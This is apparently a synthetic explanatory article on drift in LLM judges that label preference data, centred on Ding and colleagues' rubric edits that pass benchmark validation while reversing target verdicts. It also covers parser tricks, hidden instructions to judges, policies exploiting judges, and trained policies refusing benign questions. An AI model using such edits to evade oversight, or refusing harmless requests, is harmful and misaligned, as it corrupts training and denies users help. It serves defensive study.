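# Detecting Drift in the LLM Judges Used to Align AI Models

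## How a judge's verdicts train a model, and how they can drift

Developers of large language models first train a model to predict text, then align it by training it further to give helpful and harmless answers. For alignment, they long relied on people to compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. People are slow and expensive, so many developers now give the comparison to another language model, the LLM judge, along with a rubric of written criteria to apply. Each verdict becomes a preference label, a record of which answer the judge preferred, and developers use these labels to train the policy, the model being aligned.

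Training a model on a judge's verdicts works only as far as those verdicts match the ones careful people would give. Teams usually check this on a set of human-labelled cases before they use the judge. Later, someone may edit the rubric, the provider may replace the model, or users may start asking about other things. Judge drift is a change over time in how the judge's verdicts relate to the reference, meaning the human or otherwise trusted verdicts that the team checks the judge against. Drift can be accidental or deliberate, and a judge that has drifted may still pass the original check.

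### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant, "Why won't my bread rise? Short answer please." The policy produces two responses. Response A is "Dead yeast." Response B says that the yeast is probably old, and that a spoonful stirred into warm sugar water should foam within ten minutes if it is alive. A program pastes the question, both responses and the rubric into a template and sends it to the judge model. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) contains a similar template, which has slots for the instruction and both responses and ends with a command to decide which response is better, in a fixed output format. In that system the judge must also propose its own rubric before deciding; in other systems people write the rubric in advance.

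The rubric for the bread question might have two criteria: the response is correct, and it gives the user enough to act on. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a list of weighted criteria, so a response's score is the weighted sum of its scores on each criterion. A judge can score both responses this way, or it can read the criteria and name a winner directly. In the bread example, it names a winner by returning text that ends in "B". A few lines of code, called a parser, extract the letter, and a voting rule may combine several runs. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) counts the choice of model, the prompt and the post-processing of the output as separate steps in a judging system. The term "evaluator" covers the judge model, rubric, prompt, parser and any voting rule together.

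Now suppose someone adds a line to the rubric saying that respect for the requested length comes first. The judge picks A, reversing the label, although the question, the two responses and the judge model haven't changed. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) expresses this dependence in its notation by writing the label as a function of the question and the two responses *given* the rubric, with the judge's parameters held fixed.

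### What a wrong label does in training

A common way to train on such labels is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced to avoid training a separate reward model. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\,\big[g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big], \qquad g(y) = \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

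Here x is the question, y_w is the winning response and y_l is the losing one. π_θ is the probability the policy gives a response, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model (DPO's "reference model", which is unrelated to the reference verdicts above). The difference g(y) therefore measures how much training has raised a response's log-probability. The constant β sets how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to the frozen copy, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The margin m is positive when training has raised the winner's log-probability more than the loser's, and the loss shrinks as m grows.

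Each training step makes the winning response more likely and the losing one less likely. The step is larger when the model's own ranking of the two conflicts with the label. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

A wrong label swaps y_w and y_l. The formula contains no other information about which response is better, so training proceeds as if the label were right. At the start the margin is zero, and a wrong label pushes as hard as a correct one in the opposite direction, but later it pushes harder. If the policy has learned from other pairs to favour useful answers, and its margin for B over A has reached 2, a correct label on the bread pair carries a weight of about 0.12 and a wrong one about 0.88, roughly seven times as much.

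The distribution of wrong labels matters more than their number. If a large group of similar pairs shares one margin and a fraction e of their labels are wrong, the loss is lowest at a margin of ln((1−e)/e). The margin settles near 2.2 with 10% of labels wrong and near 1.1 with 25% wrong, so scattered errors weaken a preference without reversing it. But if wrong labels make up 10% of the data and all fall on one kind of question that makes up 15%, two thirds of the labels for that kind are wrong and its margin settles at about −0.7. The policy then learns the reverse preference for those questions, while the rest of its training looks healthy. In practice, training on one kind of question also affects a policy's answers to others, so the separation is never this clean. Still, a rubric edit is likely to produce concentrated errors, because a criterion applies to some kinds of question and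 not others.

### How widely rubric-guided judges now train models

DPO is the simpler case. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 instead feeds the judge's scores directly into reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained writes a response, receives a score and adjusts. Where a question has a known answer, as in mathematics, a program can supply the score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats that setting as a rubric with a single criterion, whether the output matches the known answer, and extends it to longer checklists for questions without one. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses weighted rubrics for each question to train a model to write research reports from web searches. For the same type of task, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) has a judge score each criterion from 0 to 4. The weighted mean makes up half of the reward, and format, citations and use of search make up the rest.

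None of this costs much. *Autorubric* (2026) used a hosted Google model, still in preview, to supply the reward for fifty training steps, for about $12 in total. *OpenRubrics* (2025) built its dataset using one hosted model to write the rubrics and another, from a different company, to make the judgements.

According to Shan and Shao, the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 describe rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation. DeepSeek-V4's developers, for example, combined rubric-guided training data with a judging model for tasks that are hard to verify. The practice has therefore reached large production models, but Shan and Shao add that companies often document it only in part, so it is hard to tell how much of the training depends on it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of research systems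 and finds rubrics used both as direct rewards in reinforcement learning and to build or filter the pairs for DPO.

A DPO run starts from a file of labelled pairs, so an investigator checking for drift can have another evaluator judge the same pairs months later. Reinforcement learning uses each score immediately, so the investigator can re-judge the responses only if someone logged them with their scores.

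### Agreement, and the two sets of cases

Agreement is the share of cases on which the judge's verdict matches the reference label. A team measures it on the benchmark domain, the labelled cases used to validate the judge before use. The team then applies the judge to the target domain, the cases it wants judged, which usually have no reference labels.

Imagine 100 cases of each kind and an edit to the rubric between two versions of the evaluator. The numbers are invented:

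| Verdicts that match the reference | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark domain, 100 cases | 80 | 81 |
| Target domain, 100 cases | 75 | 60 |

The team sees only the upper row, where the edit is a slight improvement. To see the lower row, it would have to pay people to label target cases. Ding and colleagues call it rubric-induced preference drift when a rubric edit maintains agreement on the benchmark domain, within a small tolerance, but lowers it on the target domain by more than a set margin.

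The upper row also doesn't show how many verdicts changed. A flip is a case on which the old and new evaluators give opposite verdicts. With only two possible verdicts, every flip either repairs an error or makes one, so a rise from 80 to 81 could come from a single flip or from eleven repairs and ten new errors. A fall from 75 to 60 requires at least fifteen flips. Counting flips doesn't require reference labels, but telling repairs from new errors does.

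### What can change, and who can change it

The rubric and the prompt around it are the easiest parts to alter, and people routinely edit them. An engineer may clarify an ambiguous phrase, or a policy team may add a criterion after a complaint. Software can also edit the rubric. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe methods that sort a judge's scoring errors into patterns and generate a rubric patch for each. Any of these edits can shift verdicts by accident, because judges are sensitive to wording. The same survey cites work in which minor rephrasings of the rubric changed safety judges' verdicts even though the behaviour being judged stayed the same. Someone may also alter the rubric to shift verdicts on purpose. Ding and colleagues consider an attacker who can edit only the rubric. In their experiments, such edits lowered agreement on the target domain while the judge still passed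 the benchmark check.

Some systems are designed to keep rewriting their rubrics during training, as *DR Tulu* does. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy generates the rubrics for its own further training, and in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) it applies them as well. In the latter work, the policy did almost as well with its own rubrics and judgments as with those of a much stronger outside model, with average success of 72.26% against 73.10%. Training the policy to write better rubrics raised its average to 74.84%. But the evaluator then changes along with the policy, so unless the team saves copies during training, it has no earlier evaluator for comparison.

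Many teams use a judge model through a provider's API, as in *Autorubric* and *OpenRubrics*. The provider can deliberately replace the model behind a name, sometimes without announcing it, so a team's judge can change without the team intending it. Teams also switch judges deliberately, to save money or because a provider retires the old model. A team that runs the model on its own machines controls when it changes, although an insider could substitute a judge with altered weights.

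Fewer people watch the parser and the voting rule, because they look like routine code. Suppose the parser takes the first "A" or "B" that stands alone in the judge's output. If a new model version begins its answers with "Comparing A with B", A will win every time. A change from majority voting to unanimity is harder to notice. It removes the pairs on which the runs disagree from the training data, and these are the difficult ones. Changing the numerical weights of the criteria in a system like *DEEPRUBRIC* would also change the reward, even if the rubric's wording stayed the same. Engineers make most of these changes during maintenance, but anyone with access to the code could make them to steer the labels.

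The incoming cases can change even when the evaluator does not. Users ask new questions, or the company launches in another language. Training also changes the cases, because the policy's responses improve. Shan and Shao observe that a criterion such as "factual accuracy" means something different when most responses are correct than when most are wrong. Agreement can fall even though the evaluator would still give every old case the same verdict. This is usually unintentional, but someone who selects the prompts could favour kinds of question that the judge is known to handle poorly.

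Finally, the human standard can move. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners grade a model's outputs with a tool that then built automatic checks to match their grades. The standard task was to extract named entities from 100 tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading changed their criteria, an effect the researchers call criteria drift. Participants added criteria when they saw new types of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first failed any output with an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that *most* entities be proper nouns. One of the two also reported marking outputs as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

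A study of nine people in sessions of about an hour cannot show how common this is among professional annotators who work from fixed guidelines. But it can happen under ordinary conditions, so human labels may not be a fixed reference. If the graders' standard changes, the evaluator's agreement with their new labels falls even though the evaluator hasn't changed. If the team keeps the old labels, agreement stays steady, but those labels reflect a standard the graders no longer accept. Managers can also change the standard deliberately by adopting a new content policy.

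A judge can also have serious weaknesses from the start, which are not drift and which a comparison of its old and new versions will not reveal. An attacker can hide instructions to the judge inside a response, and Al Masoud and colleagues review attacks of this type. Judges also err without an attacker. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for high scores on a criterion whose required content is missing from the response. Drift can be hard to distinguish from exploitation of a fixed judge, because a policy that trains against the same judge for long may learn to produce responses that exploit it. Anyone who tracks agreement then sees the same decline as from a change in the incoming cases.

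### Where drift might show

An investigator can look for drift in the judge's verdicts, the trained policy, or benchmark scores. The verdicts are closest to the cause. In the bread example, the old judge picks B and the new one picks A, and anyone who kept the old version can see the change the same day. The effect on the policy appears later. If enough labels reversed, the policy starts to answer practical questions in two words, though a change in the training data or settings could produce the same habit. Benchmark scores, the finished model's results on standard tests, are the easiest to obtain but the furthest from the cause. They average over many kinds of question, and where an LLM judge does the scoring, a change in that judge can change the scores even if the policy stays the same.

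## Rubric edits that pass validation and change verdicts elsewhere

A team that edits its rubric will usually rerun the benchmark check and adopt the new rubric if agreement has held. Ding and colleagues asked how much verdicts on other cases could change while that check still passed. They found rubrics that preserved a judge's agreement on the benchmark domain but reduced it by as much as 27.9 percentage points on the target domain. However, they were deliberately searching for harmful rubrics, and there is much less evidence about edits made in good faith.

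### The definition and the experiment

Write A_B(R) for a judge's agreement with the reference on the benchmark domain under rubric R, and A_T(R) for its agreement on the target domain. An edit from R to R′ causes rubric-induced preference drift (RIPD) when both of these hold:

$$A_B(R') \ge A_B(R) - \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_T(R') < A_T(R) - \tau$$

Here ε is the tolerance on the benchmark domain and τ is the margin on the target domain. The judge model and the reference labels stay fixed, so any change in agreement comes from the rubric. The invented example of 100 cases in each domain meets the definition for any τ below 15 points. An edit can meet both conditions whatever the editor intended. Because agreement is measured against the reference labels, an edit that improves the verdicts can count as drift if the target labels are poor.

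Ding and colleagues built four benchmark–target pairs from five public datasets of preference labels. Two pairs, Ultra-Real and Ultra-Creative, concern helpfulness. Both use UltraFeedback as the benchmark and take their targets from Chatbot Arena, a platform where people compare two models' answers. The target is real-world questions in Ultra-Real and creative writing in Ultra-Creative. The other two pairs concern harmlessness. SafeRLHF-RMB uses PKU-SafeRLHF as the benchmark and RMB as the target, while Anthropic-SafeRLHF uses Anthropic's hh-rlhf as the benchmark and PKU-SafeRLHF as the target.

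Ding and colleagues used each dataset's own labels as the reference. They describe all five datasets as human preferences, but UltraFeedback's labels come from AI feedback. In the helpfulness pairs, both the questions and the source of the labels therefore change, and a rubric can maintain its agreement with an AI's preferences while its agreement with people's preferences falls.

The starting rubric for helpfulness was a widely used paragraph from MT-Bench, an older test of chat models, and the one for harmlessness was a human-written list of three criteria. Ding and colleagues ran an automated search, with Qwen3-14B as the judge, for rewritten rubrics that met both conditions. They then measured the chosen rubrics on 1,000 test cases from each domain that they hadn't used to choose them, so the losses below don't come from fitting a rubric to particular cases.

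### What happened to the verdicts

The table shows Qwen3-14B's agreement before and after the edit. The last two columns show the effect, in percentage points, of the same edited rubrics on two judges that the search had not used.

| Pair | Benchmark agreement | Target agreement | Target change, Gemma-3-27B | Target change, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Real | 0.728 → 0.732 | 0.619 → 0.524 | −5.2 | −7.0 |
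| Ultra-Creative | 0.728 → 0.721 | 0.591 → 0.545 | −2.1 | −4.9 |
| SafeRLHF-RMB | 0.686 → 0.706 | 0.826 → 0.547 | −21.7 | −18.8 |
| Anthropic-SafeRLHF | 0.674 → 0.691 | 0.698 → 0.627 | −3.2 | −3.9 |

A judge that chose between two responses at random would match the reference half the time, so 0.524 and 0.547 are close to chance. Qwen3-14B's agreement with the reference on the RMB cases fell from 0.826 to 0.547, so at least 279 of its 1,000 verdicts reversed. Benchmark agreement rose by two points after the same edit, so a team that saw only the benchmark would have taken the new rubric for an improvement.

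The largest fall, 27.9 points, depends a good deal on the choice of datasets. When Ding and colleagues reversed that pair, with RMB as the benchmark and PKU-SafeRLHF as the target, the search lowered target agreement by only 1.6 points, from 0.690 to 0.674. Target agreement fell by 3.2 points when they reversed the Anthropic pair, and by 3.9 points with a third helpfulness target, problem solving. RMB's labels may depend on some quality that barely affects PKU-SafeRLHF's labels, so that a rubric can ignore it without lowering agreement with PKU-SafeRLHF. Most of the seven pairs lost between 1.6 and 9.5 points.

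Ding and colleagues attribute the lost agreement to a change in how the judge weighs its criteria, and they give examples. In one, a user asks what a startup founder might say at a party to introduce a marketing business. One response is a single pitch, and the other offers two phrasings and a remark about tone. The reference and the judge under the original rubric both preferred the second response. Under the edited rubric, the judge chose the single pitch on the ground that the other response went beyond the request. In another example, the user asks, "Do you cheat when playing games?" Both responses deny it, one in a single sentence and the other with an explanation of why cheating is unfair. The reference favours the explanation, but the edited harmlessness rubric led the judge to favour the bare denial because it engages less with the premise.

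Neither of the new verdicts is absurd. In a third case the user had asked for a short answer to a technical question, and the edited rubric favoured the shorter response, as many readers would. The harm comes from many such verdicts leaning the same way, towards brevity on one task and disengagement on the other. The cases show how a verdict can flip, but Ding and colleagues picked them as illustrations, so readers can't use them to estimate what share of the flips follows this pattern.

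### Transfer to other judges

Although the search used only Qwen3-14B, target agreement also fell on all four pairs when Gemma-3-27B or DeepSeek-V3 was the judge. Benchmark agreement for these two judges never fell by more than 1.5 points, and Gemma's rose by 8.5 points on SafeRLHF-RMB. With 1,000 cases, chance can produce the smallest target losses, of two or three points, but the losses of around 20 points are far too large to be explained that way.

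Ding and colleagues repeated the search with a smaller judge, Gemma-3-12B, and tested the resulting rubrics on that model, Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3. They call the harmlessness results weaker and more mixed, based on the absolute gap between benchmark and target agreement. Target agreement fell in all twelve combinations of pair and judge, by between 1.1 and 21 points, but the gap can hide such a fall. On SafeRLHF-RMB, Gemma-3-27B began with much higher agreement on the target than on the benchmark. When its target agreement fell 21 points, from 0.829 to 0.619, the gap narrowed from 0.242 to 0.044, which made the domains look closer together. Anyone who monitors such a gap should also look at the two agreement figures.

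Giving a bad rubric to a second judge won't expose the problem if the rubric's effect transfers, because both judges will read the rubric the same way and agree on the wrong verdicts.

### Whether the edited rubrics look worse

Ding and colleagues tested whether the drift came from bad edited rubrics that a careful reader would have rejected. They had a separate language model compare each edited rubric with the original thirty times, in random order and without being told which was which. The model chose the edited rubric in every comparison on all four pairs, so Ding and colleagues conclude that poor rubric quality does not explain the drift.

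The test does not support a conclusion that strong. The evaluating model preferred nearly every rewrite. Rubrics from two other refinement methods also won all their comparisons, and rubrics from random rewriting won all of theirs on the helpfulness pairs, 87% on Anthropic-SafeRLHF and 43% on SafeRLHF-RMB. The original helpfulness rubric is one paragraph, while the rewrites are a page long, with headings and a decision procedure. The evaluating model was told to look for clear priorities and a decision structure, so it had a reason to favour the longer text regardless of how that text affected verdicts. Repeating one comparison thirty times also provides little more evidence than repeating it a few times, and no person took part in the test.

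The test's result is still useful to a team that lets a language model review its rubric edits. When asked which rubrics were better designed, the model chose the ones that had done the most damage.

### Policies trained on the changed labels

Ding and colleagues next tested whether the changed verdicts affected training. For Ultra-Real and Anthropic-SafeRLHF, they had Qwen3-14B label 20,000 response pairs from each domain under the original rubric and again under the edited one, then trained policies on each set of labels with DPO. The starting models had about 2 and 8 billion parameters. For harmlessness, they used versions without built-in safety training so that a model's existing caution would not obscure the effect of the labels.

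Each policy then wrote four responses to each of 1,000 new prompts per domain. A reward model (a model trained to score responses) selected the best of the four, and DeepSeek-V3 compared the two policies' selected responses. The table gives the larger model's results as the win rate of the policy trained under the edited rubric against the one trained under the original, with ties counted as half a win. A win rate below 50% means that DeepSeek-V3 preferred the policy trained under the original rubric more often.

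| Training pairs | Test prompts | Ultra-Real | Anthropic-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark only | Benchmark | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| Target only | Target | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Benchmark and target | Benchmark | 39.7% | 23.9% |
| Benchmark and target | Target | 43.0% | 34.1% |

The top row is the most troubling for anyone who relies on validation. These policies lost even though they were trained only on benchmark pairs and tested only on benchmark prompts, in a domain where the judge's agreement had risen slightly after the edit. Ding and colleagues argue that a judge can do well on a fixed set of comparisons and still teach a policy preferences that work out badly on the new responses it writes, which nobody had validated. Repairs and new errors may also have cancelled out in the agreement figure, and if the new errors all favour brevity, the policy will learn brevity. The experiment does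 not distinguish between these explanations.

Adding benchmark pairs to the target pairs did not protect the policy either. The mixed training produced the lowest figure in the table, 23.9%.

The size of the drop in agreement also predicted the damage to policies poorly. Target agreement fell by 7.1 points on Anthropic-SafeRLHF and 9.5 on Ultra-Real, yet the Anthropic-SafeRLHF policies did worse in three of the four comparisons. Ding and colleagues trained no policy on SafeRLHF-RMB, where agreement fell by 27.9 points, so the effect of that much drift on a model is unknown.

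Training the larger helpfulness model under the original rubric improved it over its untrained starting point, while training under the edited rubric left it about as good as that starting point or worse. The model seems to have learned a habit from the changed labels, as happens with concentrated errors in DPO. In Ding and colleagues' examples, the helpfulness policy replies with a single token where a brief explanation would have helped the user, and the harmlessness policy refuses benign questions.

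It is less certain how much worse people would find these policies, because no people scored them. DeepSeek-V3's instructions for comparing helpful responses match the original helpfulness rubric almost word for word, so the policy trained under that rubric was judged by nearly the same criteria it was trained on. For harmlessness, the instructions told DeepSeek-V3 to prioritize carrying out the request whenever the prompt was harmless, whereas the rubric behind the training labels always put safety above usefulness. A policy that refuses too often will lose under such instructions, and reasonably so, but the win rate then measures something other than safety. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3 was also used in the rubric search.

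They supplemented it with two reward models, Skywork for helpfulness and Beaver for harmlessness. On target prompts, these gave the edited-rubric policy win rates of around 40%. The same models had picked the best of each policy's four responses, so they aren't fully independent either. Still, the results from three evaluators with different training agree in direction, and the gaps in the table are too large to be chance variation among 1,000 prompts. There is good evidence that the edit changed the policies, but the evidence that it made them worse for users comes only from automatic evaluators.

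### What three remedies recovered

A later version of the work also tests three common safeguards. The table shows target agreement for Qwen3-14B under the original rubric, the edited rubric, and the edited rubric with four worked examples in the prompt, then for the majority vote of three judges, and finally for Qwen3-14B under a rubric that also had to pass a second benchmark.

| Pair | Original | Edited | Four examples | Three-judge vote | Second benchmark |
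|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Real | 0.619 | 0.524 | 0.528 | 0.561 | 0.576 |
| Ultra-Creative | 0.591 | 0.545 | 0.535 | 0.550 | 0.566 |
| SafeRLHF-RMB | 0.826 | 0.547 | 0.573 | 0.569 | 0.547 |
| Anthropic-SafeRLHF | 0.698 | 0.627 | 0.627 | 0.628 | 0.650 |

The worked examples demonstrated the intended judgments, and none came from the target domain. They had little effect on Qwen3-14B. The effect on Gemma-3-27B was larger but mixed. Four examples recovered 7.3 of the 21.7 points lost on SafeRLHF-RMB, while two examples on Ultra-Real lowered target agreement further, from 0.583 to 0.512. A team that added examples to repair a rubric could therefore make it worse without knowing.

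Voting among Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3 recovered between 0.1 and 3.7 points. Some of this gain came simply from adding judges that had lost less. On SafeRLHF-RMB, Gemma-3-27B alone scored 0.605 under the edited rubric, better than the vote's 0.569. Voting cancels mistakes that judges make independently, but all three judges read the same rubric, which shifted their verdicts in the same direction.

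The second benchmark was the most effective of the three on most pairs. Ding and colleagues added SHP, another preference dataset, for helpfulness, and the safety portion of RewardBench, a test set for reward models, for harmlessness. From the rubrics the search had already produced, they chose among those that maintained agreement on both benchmarks. This more than halved the loss on Ultra-Real, from 9.5 points to 4.3. It did not help on SafeRLHF-RMB, because the damaging rubric passed. Qwen3-14B's agreement rose from 0.869 to 0.892 on the second benchmark but still fell by 27.9 points on the target. Another benchmark seems to help only if it resembles the target in the respect that the edit changed, and a team without target labels can't easily tell whether it does.

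Even these gains overstate the protection against a deliberate attacker, because the search did not take the second benchmark into account. An attacker who knew about it could look for rubrics that satisfied both benchmarks. This concern does not apply to honest mistakes, since nobody is adapting to the check.

### Would an ordinary edit do this?

Ding and colleagues present the drift both as an attack and as something that natural-looking edits can cause. The abstract of *When Rubrics Backfire*, a version of the same work listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR, leaves out the attack and describes drift that arises from "seemingly natural, criterion-preserving rubric refinements". It also gives the 27.9% figure, which comes from the search for harmful rubrics. That search used labelled target cases and aimed to lower agreement on them, while an engineer tidying a rubric has no such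 cases and no such aim.

The work's fairest test of accidental drift is a control that used the same search method but optimized only for benchmark performance and ignored the target during the search, much as a conscientious team might. Target agreement changed by about −1.5, −0.9, +2.4 and −4.7 points on the four pairs, an average loss of just over one point. The directed search lowered target agreement for Qwen3-14B by an average of 12.3 points.

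Differences of two points also occur in these experiments even when the rubric isn't edited. DeepSeek-V3 under the original rubric has a benchmark agreement of 0.712 on Anthropic-SafeRLHF in one results table and 0.735 in another. So only one of the four changes in the control, the loss of 4.7 points, is clearly larger than this variation, and one of the other three is an improvement.

Even this control may have used target data. According to the paper's appendix, every method selected its final rubric using validation cases from both domains, by a common criterion that favoured low agreement on the target. The control is described as excluding target data from the search but leaving the selection of candidates unchanged. If the common criterion also applied here, the control picked the most damaging of the rubrics it found without target data, and the typical loss from such rubrics would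 be smaller still.

Ding and colleagues offer a rubric from random rewriting as evidence that drift can emerge without adversarial optimisation. Random rewriting lowered Qwen3-14B's target agreement by 2.1 to 4.7 points. But each method could propose up to thirty candidates, and the experiment kept the one with the lowest target agreement among those that passed the benchmark check. Suppose that thirty rewrites are harmless on average, and that their target agreement varies around the original's with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The worst of the thirty would then be about 4.7 points below the original. The result is therefore what one would expect from selecting the worst of many rewrites, most of which had little effect.

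If random rewriting were harmful in general, it should also have harmed target agreement for the two judges that took no part in the selection, Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3. For these judges, the randomly rewritten rubrics lowered agreement by only 0.5 points on average, and agreement rose in three of the eight combinations. Rubrics from the directed search lowered it by more than 8 points on average. Ding and colleagues write that all the refined rubrics degraded target agreement to some degree, but their figures contradict this in those three combinations and in one more from another baseline.

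The edits are also larger than most maintenance changes. All the methods rewrote the whole judging prompt, and the resulting rubrics are several times longer than the paragraph they replaced. A one-line clarification might have less effect, or it might have as much if the line decides close cases, but the experiments didn't test this. Ding and colleagues didn't train a policy on labels from the control or from random rewriting either, so there is no evidence on whether accidental drift of a point or two would affect a trained model.

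### What is known about harmless-looking edits

Verdicts have also changed when researchers edited rubrics without trying to do damage. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric levels but kept each level's definition, so a judge following the definitions would give equivalent scores. An engineer could make this edit in a minute and consider it cosmetic. After converting the scores back, the researchers checked whether they differed from the original scores more than two identical passes of the same judge differ from each other. Reversal did not improve consistency in any of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and no judge was fully immune, though the severity varied.

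Rewording a judge's instructions can have the same effect. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests this by giving a judge 880 items, each under two instructions that ask for the same decision in different words. The score is the share of items on which the decision stays the same, so a score below 0.8 means the verdict changed on more than one item in five. A judge can also give different verdicts when the prompt is identical, so some of the apparent sensitivity to wording is noise. *JudgeSense* notes that a judge can agree well with human verdicts in aggregate even when its verdicts on individual items change, which is also how RIPD passes a benchmark check.

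How much a rubric edit changes verdicts depends partly on how the evaluator uses the rubric. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tested an original rubric, a version with the criteria in reverse order, and a paraphrase, all with the same small OpenAI model as judge. Results tended to shift more for methods that relied on the raw rubric text. They stayed fairly steady for a method that first converted the rubric into a fixed scoring specification and later adjusted the distribution of scores.

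Clarifying a rubric is probably the most common well-meant edit. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without human labels made LLM judges agree more with one another but not with people. A team that validates edits by agreement among judges would count such a change as an improvement, even though the judges agreed no more with people than before. The paper also reviews earlier findings that representative examples and added context tended to raise agreement with people, while more complex rubrics lowered it. Ordinary edits can therefore help or hurt, much as the benchmark-only control would suggest.

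Judges can also keep their verdicts when a rubric edit should change them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criterion for 1,000 medical conversations without changing the responses, which should have reversed every verdict. Only 16.8% of verdicts flipped for responses by a Gemma model and 32.2% for responses by a LLaMA model. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some reversals may have been imperfect even though the researchers checked them by hand. Even so, a team can't assume that a large change to a criterion's text will change many verdicts, or that a deliberate correction has taken effect.

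None of these experiments tests for both conditions of RIPD, because each measures changes in verdicts or agreement on only one set of cases. Honest edits probably do cause RIPD sometimes, since verdicts change easily and a team makes many edits in a year. But the only direct measurements are the four changes in the benchmark-only control, which are small, and large drift of this kind has so far appeared only when someone was looking for it.

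### How hard the drift is to notice

Ding and colleagues describe the drift as difficult to detect through aggregate benchmark metrics or limited spot-checking. Their measurements support the claim about benchmark metrics, as the tables above show, but they did not test the claim about spot-checking. No reviewer in their experiments tried to judge from a handful of verdicts whether the rubric had changed for the worse.

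Simple arithmetic suggests that a reviewer's chance of noticing the change depends heavily on which cases they label. If they labelled 50 random cases from the RMB target, Qwen3-14B would match about 41 of their labels under the original rubric and 27 under the edited one, a drop most people would notice. On Ultra-Real it would match about 31 and then 26, a difference that chance could easily produce. If the 50 cases came from the benchmark domain, agreement would not reveal the change on either pair. A reviewer who read the judge's explanations instead could also miss the change, since each flipped verdict may look defensible, as the ones on the party introduction and the question about cheating do.

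Ding and colleagues did not test a detector either. They tested three remedies and measured how much agreement each one restored. The second benchmark is the closest to a detector because it can reject a rubric before use, but the results cover the rubrics that passed it and do not show how often it would catch harmful edits or reject harmless ones. They also did not try a check that requires less work, which is to count the verdicts that flip on unlabelled target cases. On SafeRLHF-RMB, that count would have been in the hundreds while the benchmark showed a gain.

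## Recording the evaluator and reviewing changes to it

The quickest check for drift is to find out whether anything in the evaluator has changed. A program can compare two versions of a rubric in a fraction of a second, but only if someone saved them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) explains that a score is hard to interpret when it changes after a team replaces its judge. The new judge may be more capable or have different biases, or the code around it may parse its output differently. Measuring accuracy alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

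### What to record

Yang and colleagues propose a minimal audit trail for published results. It includes the number of cases with a readable verdict, the rule for ties, the parser's success rate, and the fallback rule for what the code enters when it finds no verdict. They also want researchers to report how often verdicts change when the two responses swap places or when one of them gets harmless padding.

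A team that trains on the labels needs a fuller record, because it may have to explain individual labels months later:

| What to save | Why |
|---|---|
| Model name, version, provider and time of each call | To match a shift in verdicts to a change of model |
| Full rubric text, with the author and approver of each edit | To compare versions and find out who changed what |
| The prompt exactly as the program sent it | A template or hidden instruction can change while the rubric file stays the same |
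| Decoding settings, such as temperature and output limit | A higher temperature makes verdicts less stable, and a lower limit can cut off the output before the verdict |
| Raw output of every judgment | To run the old and new parser on the same text |
| Parser status and any fallback | To separate the judge's verdicts from those the code filled in |
| Verdicts for each run and each criterion | To see disagreement that disappears in a vote or a sum |

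The prompt belongs on the list because people sometimes alter prompts without permission. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt. Reportedly, rogue employees caused two of them and a bad update caused the third.

All this text takes up little space. At two kilobytes per judgment, 20,000 labelled pairs would fill about 40 megabytes.

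An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows the problems that missing logs can cause. Two judges debated each case for up to three rounds on LLMBar, a set of 419 response pairs designed to mislead judges. When a small model, Qwen3-4B, debated a much stronger one, GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 24 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict, reaching 89.7%. An even smaller model gained about 30 points with each of three strong partners. These gains appear to show that debate makes judges more accurate.

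But the program had saved only the verdicts, not the raw outputs or whether parsing had succeeded. It recorded A when it couldn't read a first-round output and kept the previous verdict when it couldn't read a later one. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of cases but gives unreadable output on 40% of them in the first round, and A is correct half the time. Its recorded accuracy is then 0.74. If its later outputs are readable, recorded accuracy rises to 0.90 even though its judgments haven't changed. The small model may also have adopted its partner's verdicts, since GLM-5.1 alone scores 0.900. Yang and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive because they would have to rerun the experiment to find out how often the fallback applied.

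The same fallback in a labelling pipeline would produce preference labels that aren't based on any judgment. If a new model version raised parsing failures from 1% to 10%, one label in ten would be an automatic A. These labels would be scattered errors if the pipeline randomized the order of the responses, but would all favour the newer policy if it always put that policy's response first.

### Detecting a change of model behind an API

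A team that runs the judge on its own machines can verify the weights with a checksum, but a team that uses a provider's API gets only the model's name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes drift that occurs under a single model name. An endpoint keeps the label gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and the provider considers it the same model, but its configuration may have changed since a customer evaluated it.

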